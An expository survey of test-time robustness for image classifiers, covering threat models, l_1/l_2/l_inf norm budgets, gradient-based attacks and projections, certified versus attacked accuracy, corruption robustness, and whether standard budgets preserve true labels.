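# Threat models for test-time robustness: norm-bounded attacks, common corruptions and their combination in one benchmark

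## What a test-time threat model specifies

Test-time robustness is the ability of a trained machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that take an image and return one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". An attacker can compute a change to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier return the wrong label. Noise, blur or fog in an image can also cause errors. Anyone who builds a robustness benchmark has to specify which changes count, and researchers call that specification a threat model. The term comes from computer security, but the field now also uses it for changes that involve no attacker, such as fog.

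A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each color channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Two datasets dominate the research. CIFAR-10 contains photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three color channels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, each 150,528 numbers at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it labels correctly.

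*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) later compared 186 of the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones. The leaderboard's largest CIFAR-10 track held 98 models, all from 2018 to 2024. The most robust of them had a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. It correctly classified 75.28% of the images when an attacker could shift each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by up to 8/255. Unlike clean accuracy, this figure depends on what the attacker is allowed to do.

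A test-time threat model takes the trained classifier as given and lets only the input change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes evasion, in which the attacker modifies the inputs to a finished model, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, labels, training code or model parameters. A backdoor attack needs access at both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training images and then adds the same pattern to a test image to trigger the mistake. A defense against evasion may not protect against poisoning. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, training on perturbed inputs can make a classifier more robust around each image without detecting a backdoor in the training set.

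### Goal, knowledge and allowed changes

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They insist on one mainly because a claim of robustness has to be falsifiable. Suppose a team states that its classifier withstands changes of size up to 1.5 in the l_2 norm (defined below). A successful attack within that limit refutes the claim. A successful attack that uses some other kind of change does not refute it, though it may show that the classifier is of little practical use. Without the stated limit, nobody could tell which attacks refute the claim.

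*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives formulas for two common attacker goals. Let f be the classifier, x′ the changed image and y the true label. An untargeted attack succeeds when f(x′) ≠ y, meaning the classifier makes any mistake. A targeted attack succeeds only when f(x′) = t, where t is a wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a model's measured robustness is never higher when any mistake counts. Robustness benchmarks for images normally count any mistake. In other settings, the direction of the error can matter more. Carlini and colleagues note that people who defend malware detectors may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless.

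The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the full model and its parameters, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Croce and colleagues assume a white-box attacker in their leaderboard. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption, which may look unrealistic for a model behind a company's server, with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography. It holds that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it through queries, but may not rely on a secret algorithm. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker with the same goal and the same allowed changes, but the reverse does not hold.

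A threat model specifies what the attacker knows about the model, including its defense. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) classifies a test of one fixed perturbation against one fixed defense as a non-adaptive attack, which cannot support a claim of robustness against someone who knows the defense or can keep trying. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly warns against comparing attack success rates across different threat models or goals.

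Fog and sensor noise involve no attacker, so a threat model for them omits the attacker's goal and knowledge. It describes only which changes can occur, how severe they are and, ideally, how often they happen. The German industrial specification DIN SPEC 92001-2, cited in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), likewise treats robustness to deliberate attacks and robustness to data corruption as separate properties.

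### Measuring the size of a change

The attacker's capabilities are the part of a threat model that needs a mathematical definition. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) treat each perturbation type, such as small rotations or noise of limited size, as a set of allowed changes to an input. The perturbation set of an image x, written S(x), contains all the changed versions of x that the threat model allows.

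To limit the size of noise, researchers measure it with a norm. For example, adding the change δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) to an image of only three numbers, x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The norm of δ is the size of this change.

| Norm | How to compute it | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| l_0 | Count the numbers that changed | 2 |
| l_1 | Add up the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| l_2 | Square the changes, add them, take the root: √(0.09 + 0.16) | 0.5 |
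| l_inf | Take the largest absolute change | 0.4 |

(Strictly speaking l_0 is not a norm, since doubling a change does not double the count, but everyone calls it one.) For any p of 1 or more the general formula is

‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + |δ_2|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p),

where d is the number of values in the image. As p grows, the largest single change dominates the sum, and in the limit only that change is left, which gives l_inf.

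A norm-bounded threat model allows every change whose size is at most a budget, written ε (epsilon):

S(x) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1}.

Mathematicians call the region ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε a ball, whatever its shape. The budget ε has meaning only for a stated norm. For example, with ε = 0.45, the toy change is within the budget under l_inf but exceeds it under l_1 and l_2.

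These sets are enormous. If images store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, an l_inf budget of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8. That gives 17 options per value (fewer for values near 0 or 255). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there are up to 17^3072 combinations, or about 10^3780.

### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model gets right under every change in the perturbation set. For n test images x_1, …, x_n with true labels y_1, …, y_n:

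robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σ_i min over x′ in S(x_i) of 1[f(x′) = y_i].

The bracket equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image counts as 0 if the model misclassifies any allowed version of it. Tramèr and Boneh instead use an adversarial error rate, which has a maximum in place of the minimum and equals 1 minus robust accuracy. A norm ball always contains the unmodified image (δ = 0), so robust accuracy under a norm-bounded threat model cannot exceed clean accuracy.

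Trying 10^3780 versions of an image is impossible. Croce and colleagues note that for norm balls the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and nobody knows a fast general algorithm for NP-hard problems. Researchers therefore bound the number from above and below.

An attack searches for a version of the image that the model gets wrong. Finding one shows that the image is not robust, but if the search fails, such a version may still exist that a better search would have found. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because it counts any images the attack missed as robust.

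A certificate is a mathematical proof that no version in the set changes the label. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range that each input value can take and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each value inside the network. If at the end the lowest possible score for the true label is still above the highest possible score for every other label, the image is safe. But the ranges widen at each layer and take in combinations that no real input could produce, so the proof can fail for an image that is in fact robust. The share of images with a proof, the certified accuracy, can only be too low. It is a lower bound:

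certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The gap between the bounds depends heavily on how the model was trained. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both bounds for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture, with an l_inf budget of 8/255. The first, trained to be easy to certify, kept 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, and had a certified accuracy of 35.84%, so its robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. The second, trained on inputs perturbed by an attack (ordinary adversarial training), kept 41.99% under AutoAttack. However, the verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, and Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero. The second network is probably more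 robust, but nobody has proved it. The first also had lower clean accuracy, 53.69% against 73.55%.

Croce and colleagues' leaderboard reports only upper bounds on robust accuracy, because they consider these usually much closer to the true value than lower bounds. This is sensible for comparing models, but it means that a "robust accuracy" in a table is normally the accuracy under a particular attack, and a stronger attack can later lower it.

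### Worst case and average case

Suppose a threat model allows 100 changes to an image, and a classifier labels the image correctly under 99 of them. In worst-case evaluation, the image counts as a failure and adds 0 to robust accuracy, because an attacker would pick the one change that causes an error. In average-case evaluation, the image scores 0.99 if all 100 changes are equally likely.

The average needs an ingredient that the worst case does without, namely a probability for each change. If the hundredth change is a kind of fog that turns up on half of all days, the average drops to about 0.5, while the worst case is still 0. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines corruption robustness as an average of this kind,

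E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

which is the probability of a correct answer on a random image from the data D, averaged over corruptions c from a distribution C that should approximate how often each one occurs in the real world.

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose an intermediate rule that counts an image as a failure only if the share of changes that fool the model is larger than a tolerance ρ. With ρ = 0.01 the toy image passes, and with ρ = 0.005 it fails. They argue that worst-case training lowers clean accuracy by overcompensating for rare events, since the changes that fool the model often fill only a tiny part of the perturbation set.

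Real networks can behave much like the toy image. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.85% clean accuracy. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0%. Under random noise of up to 0.03 per value, the network correctly classified 97.64% of noisy versions of the images it had originally classified correctly. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture kept 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack and scored 99.63% under the noise. The two networks therefore differ by about 46 points in the worst case but only about 2 on average. Including the images that each network misclassified from the start reverses the order under noise. The ordinary network is then right on roughly 92.6% of noisy images and the adversarially trained one on roughly 83.5%, because the latter's clean accuracy is only 83.83%.

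The choice between a worst-case and an average score depends mostly on whether someone is searching for changes that make the model fail. An attacker computes a perturbation instead of drawing it at random, so the rarity of such perturbations offers little protection. Nobody is searching when the change comes from weather, so the average is more relevant. Carlini and colleagues still see a use for worst-case tests where no attacker exists, because random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. However, the average is easy to estimate from a few hundred samples, while researchers can only bound the worst case.

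### The premise about labels

All of these scores rest on the premise that no allowed change alters the true label. If a change turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, a classifier that switches its answer to 8 is right, but the benchmark counts the answer as an error. Croce and colleagues build the premise into their definition of a perturbation set, and Carlini and colleagues call it an assumption.

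A norm cannot guarantee that a perturbed image keeps its true label. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the norm ball as a threat model rather than a full theory of what looks similar to people. The toy image above became plain gray (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and an attacker with an l_inf budget of 0.5 can do that to any image, since no value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from the middle. Whatever label a classifier gives the gray image is right for only one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, so no model could have a robust accuracy above 10%. The usual budget of 8/255 is about a sixteenth as large, and researchers have had to test on real images whether it leaves every label intact.

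## Why the l_1, l_2 and l_inf norms, and how they differ

A test set has correct labels only for its own images. To score a model on changed images, researchers need a rule for labeling those too. With a norm ball, the rule is that every image within distance ε of a labeled image gets the same label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this label propagation in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Without it, a person would have to label every changed image by hand.

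Norm balls are also convenient. Their definition is exact, so two teams that use the same norm and budget test against the same set. At every step, gradient-based attacks need to find the allowed image nearest to one that may lie outside the ball, and this is quick to compute. The simple shape also helps with proofs of robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) lists certification methods based on logic solvers, semidefinite programming and mixed-integer programming, most of which deal with one type of perturbation at a time.

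### How the norms came into use

The l_2 norm came first, and without a budget. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked how small a change r could turn the classifier's answer on an image x into a chosen wrong label t:

minimize ‖r‖_2 subject to f(x + r) = t, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

They solved this approximately with a standard optimization routine. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the average distortion was about 0.0065 per value, or less than 2/255. They had expected such changes not to affect a network's output, because imperceptible changes do not normally alter what an image shows. Random noise was far less effective. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 grayscale values per image, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network classified 51% of them correctly.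 Computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy to 0%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the l_inf norm by the limited precision of digital images. These images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not change its prediction when every value changes by less than that. An l_inf budget fits this argument because it limits the change to each value. However, the argument only covers budgets up to about 1/255, so the usual budget of 8/255 needs a different justification.

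"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. The model computes a score by multiplying each of n input values by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. The l_inf size of the change is ε no matter how many values the image has, while the effect on the score grows with n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the score rises by about 96m when ε = 8/255.

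Madry and colleagues (2018) then trained networks on images perturbed by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. In 2020 Maini and colleagues described this training as one heuristic defense that seemed to have survived stronger attacks. In mid-2018 Gilmer and colleagues had already found well over fifty papers on defenses that used the same rules: the attacker receives a random test image and may change it by at most ε in some l_p norm.

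### What each budget allows on CIFAR-10

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give 8/255 for l_inf and 0.5 for l_2 as the standard budgets, and use 12 for l_1, following Maini and colleagues. If each of an image's 3,072 values moves by the same amount a, the l_inf norm is a, the l_2 norm is √3072 times a, or about 55.4a, and the l_1 norm is 3,072a. This gives the following sizes (ignoring for now that values cannot leave the range from 0 to 1):

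| Change to the image | l_inf size (budget 0.031) | l_2 size (budget 0.5) | l_1 size (budget 12) | Within budget for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | l_inf |
| Every value by 2.3/255 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 27.7 | l_inf, l_2 |
| Every value by 1/255 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 12 | all three |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | l_2, l_1 |
| Twelve values by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | l_1 |

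An l_inf attacker can put a faint pattern over the whole image but cannot change any value by much. An l_1 attacker has a limit on the total change and can concentrate it in a few places, for instance by turning twelve values from 0 to 1. The l_2 norm is in between. It squares each change, so one large change quickly reaches the limit, but a limit of 0.5 still lets the attacker move a single value halfway across its range.

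None of the three balls contains another. The perturbation in the first row of the table is a corner of the l_inf ball and lies outside the other two. The one in the second row is in the l_2 ball but outside the l_1 ball. Changing one value by 0.5 is allowed under l_1 and l_2 but far exceeds the l_inf budget. Changing twelve values by 1 is allowed only under l_1.

Robustness in one norm guarantees some robustness in the others, but at much smaller budgets. A model that withstands every l_1 change of size up to 12 also withstands every l_2 change of size up to 12/55.4, or 0.22, which is less than half the standard budget. Robustness to l_inf changes of 8/255 guarantees l_2 robustness only up to 0.031, because an l_2 attacker could put the whole change into one value.

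Trained networks show the same gaps. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network only on l_inf perturbations of size 0.03. It kept 50.7% accuracy under l_inf attacks and 57.3% under l_2 attacks of size 0.5, but only 16.0% under l_1 attacks of size 12. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model robust to changes spread over the whole image (l_2 and l_inf) may be much weaker against sparse ones (l_0 and l_1).

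### The best small step in each norm

PGD needs to know which small step v does the most damage. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and let g be its gradient, which lists how fast L rises as each input value rises. For a small step the loss increases by about

g·v = g_1v_1 + g_2v_2 + … + g_dv_d.

The attacker wants the v that makes this sum largest while keeping ‖v‖_p ≤ α, where α is the step size. The best v depends on the norm.

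Under l_inf each value has its own limit of α, so the attacker can maximize each term separately by choosing v_i = α·sign(g_i), which raises the loss by α‖g‖_1. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes one such step with α = ε.

Under l_2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds g·v above by ‖g‖_2·‖v‖_2, with equality when v points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore v = α·g/‖g‖_2, which raises the loss by α‖g‖_2.

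An l_1 constraint limits the sum of the absolute changes to all values to α. Changing value i by one unit in the right direction raises the loss by |g_i|, so the attacker should apply the whole change to the value with the largest |g_i|. This raises the loss by α times that |g_i|.

For example, with g = (6, −3, 2) and α = 0.07:

| Norm | Best step | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| l_inf | (0.07, −0.07, 0.07) | 0.77 |
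| l_2 | (0.06, −0.03, 0.02) | 0.49 |
| l_1 | (0.07, 0, 0) | 0.42 |

After the step, the attack projects the total change back onto the ball by replacing it with the nearest change the budget allows. For l_inf it clips every entry at ±ε. For l_2 it shrinks the whole change in proportion. For l_1 it reduces the absolute value of every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero. With an l_1 budget of 0.5, the change (0.3, −0.4, 0) becomes (0.2, −0.3, 0). Each projection takes a few lines of code.

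### Why l_1 attacks needed special methods

The l_1 step is optimal for a very small move but very inefficient for searching an image, because it changes only one value at a time. In 100 steps, it can change at most 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Tramèr and Boneh therefore designed the Sparse l_1 Descent attack (SLIDE), which updates the values with the largest gradient entries together, by default the top 1%, or about 31 values on CIFAR-10. It moves each by the same amount in the direction of its gradient sign and scales the step to a fixed l_1 length. It skips values already at 0 or 1 that the step would push out of range.

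Croce and Hein found a second problem, which is that the pixel range cuts off part of the ball. This matters most for l_1, because its budget is large enough to push single values past the end of the range. Earlier attacks projected onto the ball and then clipped each value to the range, which can leave part of the budget unused. Consider an image with two values, (0.9, 0.5), a budget of 0.5, and a step that would raise the values by 0.6 and 0.5. Projecting onto the ball reduces the rises to 0.3 and 0.2. But the first value can only rise by 0.1, so after clipping the rises are 0.1 and 0.2, and the attack has used only 0.3 of its budget. The exact projection onto the cut-off ball gives rises of 0.1 and 0.4, which use the whole budget. Croce and Hein proved that the exact projection takes essentially no longer to compute than projecting onto the ball alone.

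The pixel range also changes the best step. An attacker can move a value only as far as 0 or 1, then has to move the value with the next-largest gradient entry, and so on until the budget runs out. A value at a random position can move 0.5 on average in a given direction, so a budget of 12 should cover about 24 values. Croce and Hein calculated that the expected number is somewhat larger. Their result partly justifies changing many values at once, as SLIDE does, though the right number depends on the image and the gradient.

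Their own attack, l_1-APGD, adapts the number of values it updates as it runs. It starts with a fifth of all values, then narrows its updates according to how many values the best perturbation so far has changed. It also searches first in a ball with three times the allowed radius, then in one with twice the allowed radius, and finally in the allowed ball. With 100 steps and a budget of 12, SLIDE reduced one l_2-trained network's accuracy to 48.8%, and l_1-APGD reduced it to 37.1%.

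Weak attacks are also poor for training. A network that Maini and colleagues trained on l_1 perturbations from PGD kept 69.1% accuracy under that attack but 7.9% under a wider set of l_1 attacks. Croce and Hein suspect that ordinary l_1 PGD always changes a similar number of values, so the network is never trained on the rest of the l_1 ball. Their network trained with l_1-APGD kept 60.3% accuracy under an ensemble of l_1 attacks, compared with 51.9% for the best earlier model, though they could not fully explain why the training worked.

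An l_1 attacker may concentrate the change in a few values but often does not need to. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the l_1 budget and added a cap on the change to any single value. In 18 tests on ordinarily trained networks, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. On an ImageNet network with a total budget of 20, l_1-APGD succeeded on 89.03% of images without a cap and on 84.99% with a cap of 4/255. The cap has to be applied during the search, because clipping a finished perturbation was up to 88 percentage points less successful. Results varied more on adversarially trained networks, so a low l_1 score does not by itself show that a model is weak against large, isolated changes.

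### Norms and human perception

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a norm ball does not match the set of images that look like the original, because it leaves out some of those images and includes others that look different.

Images that look alike can be far apart in l_p norm. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. Both still looked like the originals, but they were at least 15.83 away from them in l_2 and 0.87 in l_inf, roughly thirty times the standard budgets. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is a large change in any l_p norm.

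For the second failure, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label images. Some saw unmodified images, some saw images changed to fool only a network, and some saw images changed by about the same amount to fool people too. For the l_0 test, a member of the team edited digits by hand. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

| Size of change | Unmodified | Designed to fool a network | Designed to fool people too |
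|---|---|---|---|
| l_0: about 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l_2: 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_inf: 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

However, these results are weak evidence about today's CIFAR-10 budgets, because an l_2 size of 6 is twelve times the standard 0.5, and an l_inf size of 0.1 is about three times the standard 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller thresholds might make it impossible to fool people.

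No simple replacement for these norms stands out. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports an experiment that measured when people could just notice a change to an image. Neither pixel norms nor several alternatives, including a widely used structural similarity index, matched people's judgments. The rarely used l_3 norm came closest, but it still left a lot of variation.

Some norms may still preserve labels better than others. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, searched MNIST for similar-looking images with different labels and found a 7 and a 9 that are only 19.9 apart in l_1 and 3.21 in l_2. Changing all 784 values by 0.25 leaves a digit that people can easily read, but the change has an l_1 size of 196 and an l_2 size of 7. Any l_1 or l_2 budget that allows this change therefore also allows turning that 7 into the 9. An l_inf budget of 0.25 does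 not, because the two digits differ by almost 1 in at least one pixel. Goodfellow adds that l_0 and l_1 can do better in other examples.

Gilmer and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would hold even if a norm matched perception perfectly. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make the changed input indistinguishable from the original, and found none. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because the viewers are on the streamer's side. Spammers write their messages from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock it over. To show how little norm robustness might help, they took Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, then the best defense under the usual rules, and changed only the background of each image. The digits stayed readable, but accuracy fell to 0%.

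An attacker can also try unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Many defenses make this easier. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard misclassifies about one unmodified image in 16, compared with one in 200 for the best ordinary classifier.

Norm robustness can be a reasonable minimum requirement even if it is far from sufficient for security. If every image in a norm ball clearly keeps its label, a model that fails inside the ball has made a real mistake, and we can say so without a theory of human vision. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm ball as a toy problem that was easy to score and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. By 2018, this had mostly not happened. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks hardened against l_inf changes still fail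 on small rotations, and argues that any single, simply defined perturbation type is probably insufficient.

The minimum-requirement argument is sound for an ideal classifier, which would lose nothing by meeting the requirement. Real models usually lose clean accuracy, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often they are attacked. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model beats an undefended one only if attackers who stay within the norm bound are present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the others about how to count errors. He thought that how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error matters more for security than the number of errors.

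## Where the standard budgets come from and whether they are justified

Norm robustness is a sensible minimum requirement only if the budget is too small to change any image's true label. Croce and colleagues took their leaderboard's budgets from earlier papers, where they say the budgets were chosen "such that the true label should stay the same".

### How the numbers became standard

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used l_inf budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in the experiments that made PGD training popular. They wanted the allowed changes to capture which images look alike to people, and they treated the l_inf ball as a natural starting point. This aim does not determine a specific budget, and the paper presents 0.3 and 8/255 as experimental settings. Against the strongest attacks they tested, the MNIST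 network kept 89.3% accuracy and the CIFAR-10 network 45.8%. According to Croce and colleagues, researchers then commonly tested new attacks on these published models, which probably helped make the budgets standard.

The MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget because most MNIST pixels are black and most of the rest are close to white. A change of 0.3 turns a 0 into at most 0.3 and a 1 into at least 0.7, so rounding each value to 0 or 1 removes the perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of an MNIST network trained on l_inf perturbations had learned a similar filter, which ignores values below a threshold. Rounding does not work on color photographs, where values in the middle of the range carry information.

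Mądry and colleagues questioned an earlier paper's result of 70% accuracy at an l_inf budget of 0.7, because an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn any image gray.

Other papers use different budgets. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.1 as the typical MNIST budget. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests CIFAR-10 networks against l_inf, l_2 and l_1 attacks, with respective budgets of 2/255, 0.5 and 12 in one setting and 8/255, 1.5 and 12 in the other. Maini and colleagues used an l_2 budget of 2 on MNIST and note that an earlier defense by Schott and colleagues used 1.5.

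| Dataset and norm | Most common budget | Other budgets in use |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l_inf | 0.3 | 0.1 (Yang and colleagues) |
| MNIST, l_2 | 2 | 1.5 (Schott and colleagues) |
| MNIST, l_1 | 10 | |
| CIFAR-10, l_inf | 8/255 | 0.03 (Maini and colleagues), 4/255 (Tramèr and Boneh), 2/255 (Jin and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 | 0.5 | 1.5 (Jin and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10, l_1 | 12 | 2000/255, or about 7.8 (Tramèr and Boneh) |
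| ImageNet, l_inf | 4/255 | 0.005, or about 1.3/255, on a subset of classes (Yang and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, l_1 | none | 20 (Shirian and colleagues) |

Some of these differences are trivial, such as the one between 0.03 (7.65/255) and 8/255. Others make results impossible to compare. An l_1 attacker with a budget of 12 can change an image about 1.5 times as much as one with a budget of 2000/255, so little can be inferred about a model's score against the stronger attacker from its score against the weaker one.

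### Are the classes further apart than the budget?

A budget is certainly too large if it lets an attacker turn one correctly labeled image into another with a different label. It is also too large if an attacker can turn two images with different labels into the same third image, because no classifier can give that image two labels. With a budget of ε, neither is possible if the images are more than 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues therefore used exact search to measure the l_inf distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image of another class. The last column below divides the smallest of these distances by 2ε, so a budget passes this test if its value is above 1.

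| Dataset | Budget ε | Closest two training images | Closest test and training image | Smaller distance / 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images because they were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet, which contains only some of the ImageNet classes, had a few similar exceptions. All four datasets pass. MNIST would still narrowly pass at the more common budget of 0.3, with a ratio of 1.2.

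Yang and colleagues also proved that separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. They conclude that the usual loss of clean accuracy comes from current training methods, not from the task itself.

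The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every image in each class, while a real one has only a training set. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when the classes are separated, an image can be closer to an image of another class than to images of its own. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would then misclassify it even without an attack. Yang and colleagues themselves say that measurements on a finite dataset do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution it came from.

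The l_inf result does not hold for l_1 or l_2. Goodfellow found a 7 and a 9 in MNIST that look similar, and the image halfway between them is 9.95 from each in l_1 and about 1.6 in l_2. These distances are within the common MNIST budgets of 10 and 2, so no classifier can be robust on both digits at either budget, though one such pair hardly affects a score.

A bigger problem is that the test is too easy to pass. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) proposes setting each dataset's perturbation size to half the minimum distance between its classes. This replaces convention with a measurement, though the paper notes that the value is unrelated to what people can perceive. With Yang and colleagues' figure for CIFAR-10, the rule would give 0.106, or 27/255. But Sharif and colleagues made people mislabel most CIFAR-10 images with l_inf changes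 of about this size. This is possible because an attacker can create images that the dataset doesn't contain, such as one halfway between a cat and a dog.

### Changes that alter what people see

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether changes within the budget preserve the label by looking for what they call invariance-based adversarial examples. An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer for an image that still shows a 3, whereas an invariance-based one turns the 3 into a 5 without changing the model's answer. If every image within the budget keeps its original label, no invariance-based examples can exist there.

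They automated the search on MNIST. For each test digit, the program took training images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly to line them up, and chose the closest one. It then made the test digit as similar to that image as the budget allowed. For l_0, it also grouped the pixels that differed between the two images into clusters and tried copying only some of the clusters. This produced 100 images for each norm. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

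Forty people each labeled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people gave the same new label.

| Change to the digit | Share of images with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| l_0, automated (about 26 pixels on average when successful) | 55% |
| l_inf of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| l_inf of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l_inf of 0.4, automated | 37% |
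| l_inf of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Changes within the standard MNIST budget of 0.3 can alter the digit people see. People change their answer on at least 21 of the 100 test digits. A classifier that agreed with people on every image would do the same, and the benchmark would count those changes as failures, so its robust accuracy could be at most about 79%. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 89.3%. With only 100 digits, the ceiling is uncertain by about eight points either way, but the network is probably already above it, and further gains on this benchmark would make a model worse.

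The models' answers support this. On the images with new labels at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the same label as people 33% of the time, and Mądry and colleagues' network never did. This may be partly because a filter that ignores small pixel values also ignores a new digit drawn in faint gray.

A robustness certificate does not help. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label on only 63%. On the images edited by hand, it matched the human label on 12%. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the network keeps its answer, and on many of these images the answer should have changed.

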